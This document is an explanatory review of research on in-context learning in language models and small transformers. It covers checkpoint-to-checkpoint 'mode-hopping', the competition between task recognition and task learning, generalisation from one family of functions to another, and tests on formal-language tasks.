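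The 32B model did the task more often, but not consistently. On the arithmetic task, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It could probably subtract at all three checkpoints but continued the run at the middle one, since it is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues call these switches "mode-hopping".

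Similar swings appeared in other tests. When the prompt contained 90 minor facts about Hitler's life, the 32B model named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. With flipped labels on IMDB film reviews, the 7B model never rose above 50%, while the 32B model often followed the flip. The 8B and 70B Apertus models also switched back and forth.

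The larger models did better after the same number of training tokens, but they also used more computation per token. When Wen and colleagues plotted the scores against total computation, the advantage disappeared.

The results don't support the idea, suggested by the word "mode", that the whole model switches from copying to doing tasks. Across checkpoints, the correlation between flipped-label scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic datasets it was close to zero. A checkpoint that copies in one task may therefore do another properly. Scores on paraphrases of the same dataset rose and fell together, so the switches seem to depend on the particular surface pattern as well as the task. The correlations were higher in the larger model.

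### Possible causes and remedies

Wen and colleagues first tried to rule out ordinary noise as the cause of the swings. Accuracy on the ten control datasets was stable across pretraining. The swings remained when they replaced accuracy with the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't create them, though it may exaggerate them. When they trained a 32B checkpoint for one more step, the probabilities hardly changed, even at a high learning rate. This rules out a single unlucky update as the cause, but not a slower fluctuation over many steps.

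Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is competition for limited capacity in the network. In their account, a model learns shallow circuits, such as those for copying, early in training, and more general circuits must then compete with them. The data in each stretch of training may decide which circuits prevail. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, made a stronger claim, describing the modes as different algorithms implemented by different circuits. However, their evidence is almost entirely behavioural. They didn't check whether the induction heads or any other copying circuit grew stronger when the score collapsed.

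The change in score from 81% to 0% is puzzling because the developers had shuffled the training text at random, so one stretch of 20 billion tokens should be very similar to the next. If small chance differences between stretches can cause such a change, the model must be almost evenly split between the two answers. This would fit the Bayesian reading, in which two rules explain the demonstrations about equally well and a small shift in their prior odds could change most of the answers at once.

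The first remedy was to average the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. This reduced the swings but did not remove them, which suggests that at least part of the problem is fluctuation around a better average. For the second remedy, Wen and colleagues identified parts of the original data that had pushed the arithmetic score towards copying or subtraction, and trained an intermediate 32B checkpoint further on each kind. The model kept to the intended behaviour with each selection, but switched again when trained on randomly chosen data.

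This is the best evidence that the data affect the switches. But it comes from one task and one starting checkpoint, and the researchers selected the data using the same task they used to measure success. It also doesn't show that the mechanism is competition for capacity.

### Competition between task recognition and task learning

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a competition of this sort, between task recognition and task learning, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including MiniCPM-2B, OLMo-7B and six Pythia models. The Pythia models differ in size but share the same training set-up, and their checkpoints are public.

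For each model, they took 16 evenly spaced checkpoints and the final one. Like Pan and colleagues, they measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels. They used 16 classification datasets and 16 demonstrations per prompt.

Let ΔR and ΔL be the changes in the two accuracies from one checkpoint to the next. Wang and colleagues counted an interval as competitive if

ΔR × ΔL < 0, with both changes larger than one percentage point.

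They defined the intensity of the competition as the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other. If recognition rises by four points while learning falls by two, the intensity is 0.5.

By this definition, 37.5% of the intervals were competitive for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and 56% for MiniCPM-2B. But two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The figures also depend heavily on checkpoint spacing. For Pythia-6.9B, the share was 12.5% with eight intermediate checkpoints and 53% with 32. Wang and colleagues took these results to confirm that the competition is real, but the results also suggest that the measure picks up a good deal of noise.

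Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels. The correlation was −0.591, but with so few models this could be due to chance. The pattern within Pythia is more suggestive, because those models differ mainly in size. Apart from the 1B model, the larger Pythia models had much less intense competition, as one would expect if the two abilities were competing for capacity.

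Wang and colleagues also combined the checkpoint best at recognition with the one best at learning, by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they gave each answer. For Pythia-1B, this pair reached 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary Pythia-1B and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. Two checkpoints picked at random reached 52.7%, so about 8 of the 12 points gained over the ordinary Pythia-1B came from combining any two checkpoints, and about 4 from choosing the specialists. The result is therefore weaker evidence that training had left the two abilities in different checkpoints than the full gain suggests.

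### How copying and harder tasks develop

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) asked whether in-context learning is memorisation or a general algorithm. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at successive training checkpoints. Four of their six tasks used random token sequences, which were very unlikely to have appeared in the training data. They ran 1,000 examples of each task.

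In the simplest task, a random sequence and the token after it appear once, and the model has to supply that token when the sequence appears again. A harder version inserts different random tokens into each copy of the sequence. In another task, each demonstration gives a list of four words and then repeats the word in a certain position, such as the second. The model has to work out the position and apply it to a new list. These are the scores of the finished models, including Llama 3.1 8B for comparison:

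| Task | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy after a ten-token sequence | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted | 45.2% | 76.1% | 58.9% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Repeat the first word of four | 61.9% | 85.5% | 68.0% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Repeat the second | 12.8% | 18.4% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
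| Repeat the third | 23.3% | 23.6% | 29.9% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Repeat the last | 62.6% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 90.1% | 99.1% |

The near-perfect copying can't come from memorised text, but the word-position task shows that it is far from rule induction. Picking one of the four words at random would score 25%, so Pythia-12B had learned little about the second and third positions beyond the fact that the answer was somewhere in the list. The models reliably learned only the first and last positions, even though "repeat the second word" is no more complicated than "repeat the last word".

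Accuracy depended on the tokens even in plain copying. Niu and colleagues estimated how rare a token was from its place in the model's vocabulary, since the usual method of building a vocabulary adds common tokens first. The correlation between rarity and accuracy was about −0.7 in the larger models. This contradicts Olsson and colleagues' description of a procedure that works for any tokens A and B. It doesn't fully rule out a general copying procedure, because the model may have one but represent rare tokens too poorly to use it on them.

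Longer training didn't remove the weakness. Pythia-12B could hardly copy up to step 512 of 143,000, but had begun to by step 1,000. The correlation with rarity was about 0.95 in strength at that stage, fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and then stayed there. The gap between common and rare tokens was also similar in models of different sizes.

Other abilities developed differently in the same training runs. Accuracy at translating single words from demonstrations rose gradually well into the later stages of training. Niu and colleagues also told the models to swap the capitals of two countries, so a model told that Canada's capital is now Berlin should answer that Germany's is Ottawa. Scores on this task fluctuated much more, perhaps because the answer conflicts with what the model has learned and never appears in the prompt.

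### Scores from a single checkpoint

Most experiments on in-context learning test only the final version of a model, which is one point on a curve of this kind. In the table above, Pythia-6.9B scores 17 points lower than Pythia-2.8B when random tokens interrupt the sequence. The final scores can't show whether this is a real effect of size or whether the larger model's training ended at a low point. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly complain that most research on models' internal circuits examines one model and often one checkpoint.

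The differences can also survive later training. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, taken after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion training tokens, because the earlier one had done consistently better on their tests. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8% for the later one. It also did better than the final checkpoint of pretraining. But because the researchers chose the pair for its contrast, the gap is weak evidence of how much two checkpoints usually differ.

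Further training doesn't remove sensitivity to repeated answers either. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, gave 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions made of random words. In each test, the "correct" option was in the same position in all five demonstrations and the query. Guessing would score 25%, but some models scored above 95%, and GPT-OSS referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning. Following the repeated position was sensible because it was the only useful clue, so the results show that the models can detect the pattern, but not that they would follow it when they could answer the question properly. On ordinary film reviews with four demonstrations, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the most frequent label.

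Testing several checkpoints makes a result more reliable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) averaged scores over the second half of training and called an improvement stable only if it was larger than the standard deviation between checkpoints. An experimenter could apply the same standard to a flipped-label or repeated-answer test, at least for models with public checkpoints, which excludes the leading commercial models.

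The order in which models learn simple skills is less erratic. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Neubig (2026) found that this order was similar across models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The order is based on when a model first reaches a given accuracy, so the model could still lose the skill later.

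## Transformers trained on one family of functions and tested on another

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch only on mathematical functions, so they knew every kind of rule in the training data.

Each training sequence used a new function f, picked at random from a chosen family, so the model couldn't simply store one function in its weights. The sequence listed random inputs, each followed by its output, as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The model had to predict each output from everything before it. In the basic version, each input was a list of d = 20 random numbers and f was linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. This is written f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of coefficients.

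Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the average squared error over all positions and functions:

(1/T) Σᵢ E[(M_θ(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁))²],

where M_θ is the model's prediction, T is the number of positions in the sequence and E is the average over random functions and inputs.

A model with 9.5 million parameters came close to matching least squares, the standard method of finding the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. It must have worked out new coefficients from the prompt rather than recalling memorised functions. It saw about 32 million sets of coefficients in training, and even the best of these for a given query would have left an error of around 0.2, while the model's error with 40 demonstrations was below 0.001. However, every function in this test was linear, like those in the training data.

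### A new family treated as an old one

What such a model does with a function from outside its training family is the subject of *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a separate model with the GPT-2 architecture on each of three families and tested each model on all three:

| Family | Function |
|---|---|
| Linear | w · x |
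| Quadratic | w · x², with each input number squared first |
| ReLU network | v · ReLU(Wx), a small neural network in which ReLU turns negative numbers into zero |

For comparison, they also fitted a function from each family directly to the demonstrations by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. Each transformer reached an error near zero on the family it was trained on. On a new family, its error approached the error of a function from its training family fitted to the same demonstrations. So a transformer trained on linear functions did about as badly on a quadratic function as a fitted linear function did.

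Two predictors can have the same average error and still give different answers, so this match alone doesn't prove that the transformer was fitting a linear function. A peak in the error curve is more specific evidence. When Wang and colleagues tested the linear and quadratic models on a new family, the error rose sharply at 20 demonstrations, which is also the number of coefficients, and then fell.

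An example with two coefficients shows what causes the peak. Suppose a linear learner tries to fit the function x₁² + x₂² from the demonstrations (1, 1) → 2, (−1, −0.9) → 1.81 and (1, −1) → 2. With only the first demonstration, many linear functions fit, and the learner takes the one with the smallest coefficients. With the first two, only one linear function fits, and its coefficients are very large because the two inputs are almost opposite but have similar outputs. With all three, no linear function fits exactly, so the learner can only approximate them.

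| Demonstrations | Fitted coefficients | Prediction for (2, 1), where the true answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −36.1, 38.1 | −34.1 |
| 3 | 1.0, −0.9 | 1.1 |

A learner that used the right family of functions should not fail at this point, so the peak indicates that the model is solving for 20 coefficients of the wrong kind of function. Garg and colleagues had seen a similar peak when they gave a linear model demonstrations with random noise in the answers, which a linear function can't fit either.

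They had also found that a transformer trained on ReLU networks could learn linear functions from a prompt. Every linear function is also a small ReLU network, because w · x equals ReLU(w · x) − ReLU(−w · x), so this result does not show transfer to a new family.

Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a million linear functions, and none learned to handle quadratic functions or ReLU networks. They present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, who had found that a model starts to handle linear functions outside its training list once the list has roughly 16,000 to 33,000 entries. But Raventós and colleagues had tested their models only on linear functions with new coefficients.

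### Choosing among several families

Language models are trained on many kinds of task, so Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three families together. They tested it on four others: functions of square roots, functions of cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks that use a smooth curve in place of ReLU. It did about as well on each as the best of the three single-family models. Wang and colleagues call this a "low-test-error preference", meaning the model uses whichever learned family best fits the demonstrations.

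The evidence for a choice is weaker than it looks. The ReLU-trained model was the best of the three on all four tests, so a transformer that treated every unfamiliar function as a ReLU network would have scored the same. The results on sums are still informative, because the mixed model had learned both linear and quadratic functions, yet it learned their sum no better than the ReLU-trained model did.

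The theory behind the preference extends earlier work by Lin and Lee (2024). It supposes that the training data consist of several groups of linear functions. Group α makes up a share π_α of the data and has typical coefficients w_α. After reading the demonstrations, an ideal predictor gives each group a new weight π̃, and for any two groups

π̃_α / π̃_β = (π_α / π_β) × exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

The term Ψ_μ is positive if the inputs in the prompt resemble group α's inputs more than group β's. The theorem concerns Ψ_w, which depends on how well the functions fit. Let R_α be the mean squared error of group α's typical function on the T demonstrations:

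R_α = (1/T) Σᵢ (w_α · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

If R_α ≤ R_β, then Ψ_w ≥ 0, so the demonstrations either shift weight towards the group with the lower error or leave the weights unchanged.

The published proof has a flaw. It assumes that the matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ has no eigenvalue below 1 for any demonstration, but this matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero when the input contains more than one number. The conclusion doesn't need this assumption. Wang and colleagues also assume, in effect, that the input numbers are uncorrelated across the prompt and have a mean square of 1, and this is enough to give

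Ψ_w = T(R_β − R_α) / (2(σ_y² + Tσ_w²)),

where σ_y² is the noise in the answers and σ_w² is the spread of coefficients within a group. If both are 1 and the gap in error is 4, nine demonstrations multiply the odds in favour of group α by 6.0, and no number of demonstrations can multiply them by more than 7.4. The preference levels off because the predictor also adjusts the coefficients within each group, which makes the choice of group less important.

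All the groups in the theorem contain linear functions, so it doesn't prove that a transformer will choose correctly between, say, linear functions and ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues found a similar preference in a language model, using sentences that one can sort by sentiment, topic or continent. A sentence about a chess championship in Russia is neutral, about sports and set in Europe. The labels were the strings "RqF", "IwZ" and "SdK", so only the demonstrations showed which way of sorting applied. As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's answers matched the right criterion much more often than the other two. This is good evidence that the model chose among distinctions it already knew, much like choosing the distinction between praise and blame in the four film reviews.

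### Retrieval as an explanation of success with abstract labels

Pan and colleagues counted success with meaningless labels as task learning. Wang and colleagues propose that a model can predict such labels by retrieval. It identifies the demonstration most similar to the query, based on a distinction it has already learned, and copies that demonstration's label. The label can be completely new because the model only has to copy it from the prompt.

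They first trained transformers on pure retrieval. Each input was one of five "words" from a numbered list, and its label was the word s places further down, with the same s throughout a prompt. The narrowest training set used values of s from 50 to 150, and the widest used values from 50 to 450. All the models handled familiar labels well, but those trained on the widest range did best on labels outside the training range. The model trained on more mappings also had more attention heads that behaved like induction heads.

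The second task added a calculation before the retrieval. The position of the label in the list was

floor(0.4 × w · x) + s,

where floor means rounding down. Both w and s were fixed within a prompt but changed between prompts. The model had to estimate w to tell which inputs belonged to the same class, which is the equivalent of telling praise from blame, and then find the label of that class. Training on a wider range of labels again improved performance on unseen ones. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues note that only the model trained on the widest range, with s from 100 to 2,000, did well on them.

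They then replaced w · x with a quadratic function and left the rest of the task unchanged. The models failed, even though the correct label was usually somewhere in the prompt. Training on more labels made no difference. To copy the right label, a model has to identify which demonstrations are similar to the query, and these models had learned only a linear measure of similarity.

This shows that retrieval alone can explain success with abstract labels, at least in small transformers, though large language models may sometimes succeed in other ways.

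### Two tests on Llama

To look for the same limit in a real language model, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a classification task with a random rule. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries. The researchers sampled 1,000 tokens and sorted them into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to the first 30 entries of each token's embedding. Each class had an arbitrary token as its label. Even with up to 1,000 demonstrations, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs 20 times, so that it could look up the answer. Llama-2-7B showed the same contrast.

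The model was scored only on its preferences among the ten labels, so it couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues also successfully trained a GPT-2 model to solve a smaller version of the task. A transformer can therefore learn this kind of task, although the smaller version used embeddings with only 20 entries.

However, the rule depends on the first 30 entries of a token's embedding, which don't correspond to a meaning, a spelling or a part of speech, and sorting tokens by them is never useful to the model. The result is strong evidence that Llama-3-8B can't learn an arbitrary function of its own embeddings from a prompt, but much weaker evidence about whether it can learn new rules that use ordinary properties of words.

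The other test reversed the letters of the answers. The tasks were to give antonyms, match countries with capitals, and translate English words into French or German. If the task is to give the antonym of "hot", the correct answer is "dloc". Llama-3-8B was more likely to reverse the query, which here gives "toh". Wang and colleagues argue that reversing a given word is more common in the training data than finding an answer and then reversing it.

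Both responses were rare, though. The accuracy charts stop at about 16%, so the model usually wrote neither the reversed query nor the reversed answer. The test therefore shows a preference between two things the model mostly failed to do. Spelling backwards is also hard for language models because many tokens contain several letters, a difficulty unrelated to learning rules.

### Generalising from part of a sphere

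*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same kind of experiment. It used linear functions, each defined by a vector of ten coefficients scaled to length 1. Each function is therefore a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and the angle between two points measures how different the functions are.

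They trained models on functions from only part of the sphere, a cap around a fixed point, and tested them on narrow bands at every angle from that point. They varied the half-angle of the cap, φ, from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. The models had ten layers, and each prompt contained up to 50 input–answer pairs.

When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new functions inside the cap but worse outside it. When φ was above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on functions almost opposite the centre of the cap. Goddard and colleagues call this a transition from specialised to general-purpose in-context learning. With random noise in the answers, the transition occurred at about 135°.

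These angles leave out less of the sphere than one might think. In ten dimensions, most of the surface lies close to the "equator", 90° from the centre of the cap:

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of a sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

So the models that generalised to the whole sphere had trained on almost all of it by area, but that share doesn't seem to explain why they generalised. Goddard and colleagues also found a transition near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere. The transition came at about the same angle in models with two or three layers as in those with ten. From about 45°, well before the transition, the models did better outside the cap than one would expect from the nearest training function.

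### Beating the Bayes-optimal estimator

The general-purpose models also did better outside the cap than the Bayes-optimal estimator for their training data. This estimator averages all possible coefficients, weighted by their prior probability p(w) and by the likelihood L(w) of the demonstrations:

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw.

A function outside the cap has p(w) = 0, so it contributes nothing to the average. At best, the estimator can return the nearest function inside the cap. For a cap of 120° and a test function at 175°, the nearest one is 55° away, which gives a squared error of 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformer's error was far lower.

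The transformer could beat the estimator only because it hadn't become Bayes-optimal for its training data. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a transformer's prompt can only reweight the tasks in its training distribution. One could still describe the model as Bayesian with a wider prior, but Goddard and colleagues leave open what that prior would be.

With few demonstrations, models trained on narrow caps made better predictions than least squares inside the cap, because training had already given them a rough estimate of the coefficients. The more general models, trained on wide caps, performed only about as well as least squares.

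Goddard and colleagues also limited the number of different functions in training, from 4 to 2,048, and trained 480 models with different combinations of number and angle. They found three phases:

| Training functions | New functions inside the cap | Functions outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | Poor | Poor |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

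In the first phase, the model learns only the functions in its training data. The number of functions, which is Raventós and colleagues' measure of task diversity, determines whether the model gets beyond this phase. It gets from the second phase to the third only if the functions are also sufficiently different from each other.

### Why the two results are compatible

Goddard and colleagues changed the coefficients but kept the family, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the family. This matters because a single procedure is correct for all linear functions. If X holds the inputs of the demonstrations, one per row, and y holds their answers, least squares gives

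ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This formula does not depend on where w lies on the sphere, so a model that training has pushed towards something like it can find coefficients it has never seen. But the same formula gives wrong answers for a quadratic function. The results of both experiments are consistent with models learning a general method for one family and then applying it to everything. Such a model infers new functions from its prompt, but only functions of a kind that training prepared it for.

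The transition also occurs outside linear regression. Goddard and colleagues found one at about 135° in a classification task. In small ReLU networks, it occurred at about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the parameters. So the transition doesn't always occur at 120°, but the pattern of generalising within a family seems fairly robust.

Even within the linear family, a model may need training functions that cover the right directions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained on functions from several subspaces. For example, some training functions might use only the first input number and others only the second. The model can then learn functions that use both, but its error grows as the test function moves towards directions that training never covered, such as the third number. *Learning Linear Regression with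 Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds an error term that grows with the mismatch between the structure of the training and test functions. Covering every direction isn't always enough. Goddard and colleagues' models failed outside a 15° cap, even though the functions inside it vary in all ten directions.

Unfamiliar inputs can also cause failure when the function itself is of a familiar kind. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, study a transformer with one attention layer, whose training inputs come from a fixed set of K feature vectors. It answers a query by finding demonstrations with the same feature. The share of its attention that goes to the right feature is

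e^α / (e^α + Σ e^β),

where α measures how strongly the query matches its own feature and each β how strongly it matches one of the others. If the test features are at right angles to all the training features, α and every β are zero. Attention is then spread equally, with only 1/K on the right feature, and the prediction is the average of all the demonstrated answers. Deng and colleagues prove that this is no better than guessing. Retrieval can therefore break down because the model fails to recognise that two identical inputs are the same.

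### The mix of functions in training

Azizian and Hasan (2026) argue in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, first released in October 2025, that training on a wider mix of functions involves a trade-off. They divide the problem into task selection, which means identifying the right task from the demonstrations, and generalisation from the training tasks to others from the same distribution.

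For task selection, they prove a bound on the error after T demonstrations. Its main term is proportional to

log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where π(θ*) is the probability density of the true task θ* in the training distribution. Rare tasks need more demonstrations, and how many more depends on the tails of the distribution. Take a task with a single coefficient, ten standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, log(1/π(θ*)) is about 51. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails, it is about 9.7. The bound therefore asks for about five times as many demonstrations under the normal distribution.

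Heavy tails make generalisation harder, because a small sample of tasks poorly represents a distribution with many extreme values. Azizian and Hasan's second bound tightens roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks, but is looser for heavy-tailed distributions.

They tested these predictions by training transformers on linear functions whose coefficients came from distributions with the same variance but different tails. With unlimited training functions, the normal distribution gave the best results on functions close to the average, and heavy-tailed distributions gave the best results on distant ones. With few training functions, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Heavy tails also helped on distant tasks when the model had to predict a randomly fluctuating quantity that tends to return to its average.

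The first bound assumes a Bayes-optimal predictor, and if π(θ*) is zero, the error need not shrink to zero. Goddard and colleagues' models did well on such tasks, so the theory can overestimate the error of trained transformers. Azizian and Hasan also measured only prediction error, not whether the model had identified the right task.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. They used it to measure how useful the training tasks are for the test tasks, and this measure also predicted the performance of ordinary, nonlinear transformers. More diverse training could either improve or harm performance, depending on this alignment. This fits the advantage that Goddard and colleagues' narrowly trained models had inside their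 cap. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer trained on regression tasks of varying difficulty can adapt to the difficulty of a new one, even under certain shifts between training and test tasks.

### From regression to language models

These small models, like language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. But a language model learns from text containing a huge variety of tasks, while most of Wang and colleagues' transformers had seen only one family of functions. Their failure on a second family is weak evidence about models trained on thousands. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to know whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have the same difficulty. The numerical thresholds don't carry over to language models either. The angle between two lists of coefficients is easy to measure, but there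 is no agreed way to measure the distance between tasks such as translating a sentence and sorting film reviews.

Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) found that large language models could learn linear and nonlinear functions from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues reply that the training data may have included similar functions, for example in statistical datasets. This is plausible, but it makes their claim very hard to refute. If any success counts as evidence that the function family was in the training data, no test on a model with unknown training data could show that it had learned a new kind of function. The claim can be clearly tested only on models like theirs, where the experimenter chose the training functions.

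The small models also have to give each answer without first writing out any reasoning. A language model that writes a chain of thought could propose a quadratic rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another rule if it didn't fit. None of these regression experiments tested that process, so they don't show that a reasoning model would be as likely as the small models to stick to one family of functions.

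## A large test on formal languages and puzzles

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used generated data to test GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks. Each model made about 1.89 million predictions from prompts with 0 to 100 demonstrations. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

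### Finite-state and pushdown tasks

Eight of the nine tasks have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score 50%. De Wynter classified the tasks by the simplest kind of machine that can solve them.

A finite-state automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. The PARITY task is to decide whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros. An automaton can do this with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 0 switches the state and each 1 leaves it unchanged. On the string 0010, the automaton starts at even, moves to odd, returns to even, stays there for the 1 and ends at odd, so the label is 0.

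A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a pile of symbols from which it can remove only the top one. In the Reversal task, the question is whether the part of a string after # is the reverse of the part before it. For "gfx % # % gfx", the automaton puts gfx and then % on the stack. After the #, it compares each new symbol with the top of the stack and removes the top one if they match. The stack is empty at the end, so the answer is yes. A finite-state automaton can't do this for strings of every length, because the first half may be too long for its fixed memory.

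In the other yes-or-no tasks, the model has to find the substring "abcabb" or check the result of some stack operations, a vending machine's balance, moves through a maze (in two versions), or whether a path through a network visits every point exactly once (a Hamiltonian path). In the ninth task, it has to calculate the vending machine's balance itself.

### How the data were generated

De Wynter generated the inputs with random automata. For Reversal, the automaton builds a string by drawing one symbol at a time, with probabilities that depend on the current symbol, until it draws a stop signal. The demonstrations come from one set of probabilities, P, and the test items from another, Q. The shift, δ, is the largest difference between a probability in P and the corresponding one in Q, and it takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. At the largest shift, for example, a symbol that follows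 another with probability 0.1 in P could follow it with probability 0.95 in Q. Test items come from the same distribution as the demonstrations when δ is 0 and are out of distribution otherwise.

The rule stays the same at every δ, whereas the transformers trained on linear functions had to handle a new kind of function. But the same δ can change the strings in very different ways depending on the task. Reversal strings grow from an average of 86 characters at δ = 0 to 567 at δ = 0.85, while PARITY strings stay at 17 or 18 and only the order of the digits becomes unusual.

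De Wynter also mislabelled each item with a probability of 5%, to guard against memorisation. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore score about 95%.

### Prompts that state the rule

There were seven kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Instructions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Inputs and answers |
| Description | The task and its rule in words | Inputs and answers |
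| Code | The task, with a program that generates the inputs | Inputs and answers |
| Optimised | Instructions that an algorithm has improved | Inputs and answers |
| Chain of thought | The task and its rule in words | Inputs, worked steps and answers |
| Nonsense instructions | Random words | Inputs and answers |
| Nonsense chain of thought | Random words | Inputs, steps made mostly of random words, and answers |

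The description for PARITY gives the model the rule that the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even and 0 otherwise. A model with this description doesn't need to infer the rule, and the worked steps in the chain-of-thought prompts also show how to apply it. The plain prompts and those with nonsense instructions are therefore the best tests of whether a model can find the rule from demonstrations.

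### Accuracy by task

The next table gives the best average accuracy across the models. The averages for Reversal, stack operations and Hamiltonian paths leave out Mixtral, because it ran out of tokens.

| Task | Machine | Best average | Prompt and demonstrations | Best with nonsense instructions | Best classical learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | Finite-state | 94% | Code, 50 | 92% | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
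| Hamiltonian path | Finite-state | 89% | Description, 100 | 68% | Not tested |
| Vending machine, check | Finite-state | 81% | Chain of thought, 10 | 78% | 84% (decision tree) |
| PARITY | Finite-state | 80% | Optimised, 100 | 80% | 95% (neural network) |
| Maze, missing moves | Finite-state | 77% | Plain, 100 | 74% | Not tested |
| Stack operations | Pushdown | 73% | Chain of thought, 50 | 56% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
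| Maze, whole path | Finite-state | 63% | Description, 50 | 54% | Not tested |
| Reversal | Pushdown | 61% | Chain of thought, 100 | 51% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Vending machine, sum | Not classified | 16% | Chain of thought, 5 | 8% | Not tested |

In seven of the nine tasks, the best result came with 50 or 100 demonstrations. Accuracy rose fastest with nonsense instructions and next fastest with plain prompts, partly because both started very low. Without meaningful instructions or demonstrations, a prompt doesn't specify the task or the form of the answer.

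The averages hide some large differences between models. On stack operations, GPT-4o reached 92% and Phi-3.5 only 66%.

### Comparison with classical learners

For five tasks, de Wynter also trained decision trees (which sort items by a series of simple questions), nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training items) and a small neural network. On average, the language models did clearly better than the best of these three on substrings, one point better on stack operations, and worse on the other three tasks. The best language model beat all three on every task except PARITY, where GPT-4o scored 90% and the neural network 95%.

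The classical learners and the language models each had advantages in this comparison. The classical learners trained on 2,000 items, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained. But they had to find the rule themselves, while most of the prompts stated it. They also ran on default settings, with each symbol encoded as an arbitrary number.

The nearest-neighbours method was right 72% of the time on Reversal, which is odd because it compares whole strings and cannot check one half of a string against the other. The generated strings probably contain an easier clue to the label, such as a typical length or arrangement. If so, a good score on these tasks does not prove that a learner has found the rule.

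### Nonsense instructions

When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but rose quickly with more demonstrations. De Wynter concluded that, given enough demonstrations, the wording of the prompt matters little. In four tasks (PARITY, substrings, missing maze moves and the vending machine check), the best score with random words was within three points of the best score with any other prompt. The gap was much larger in the other tasks. De Wynter counts a score as matching if it is within about one standard deviation of the best, and some standard deviations are large. On Hamiltonian paths, for example, random words gave 68 ± 20%, against 89 ± 2% with a description.

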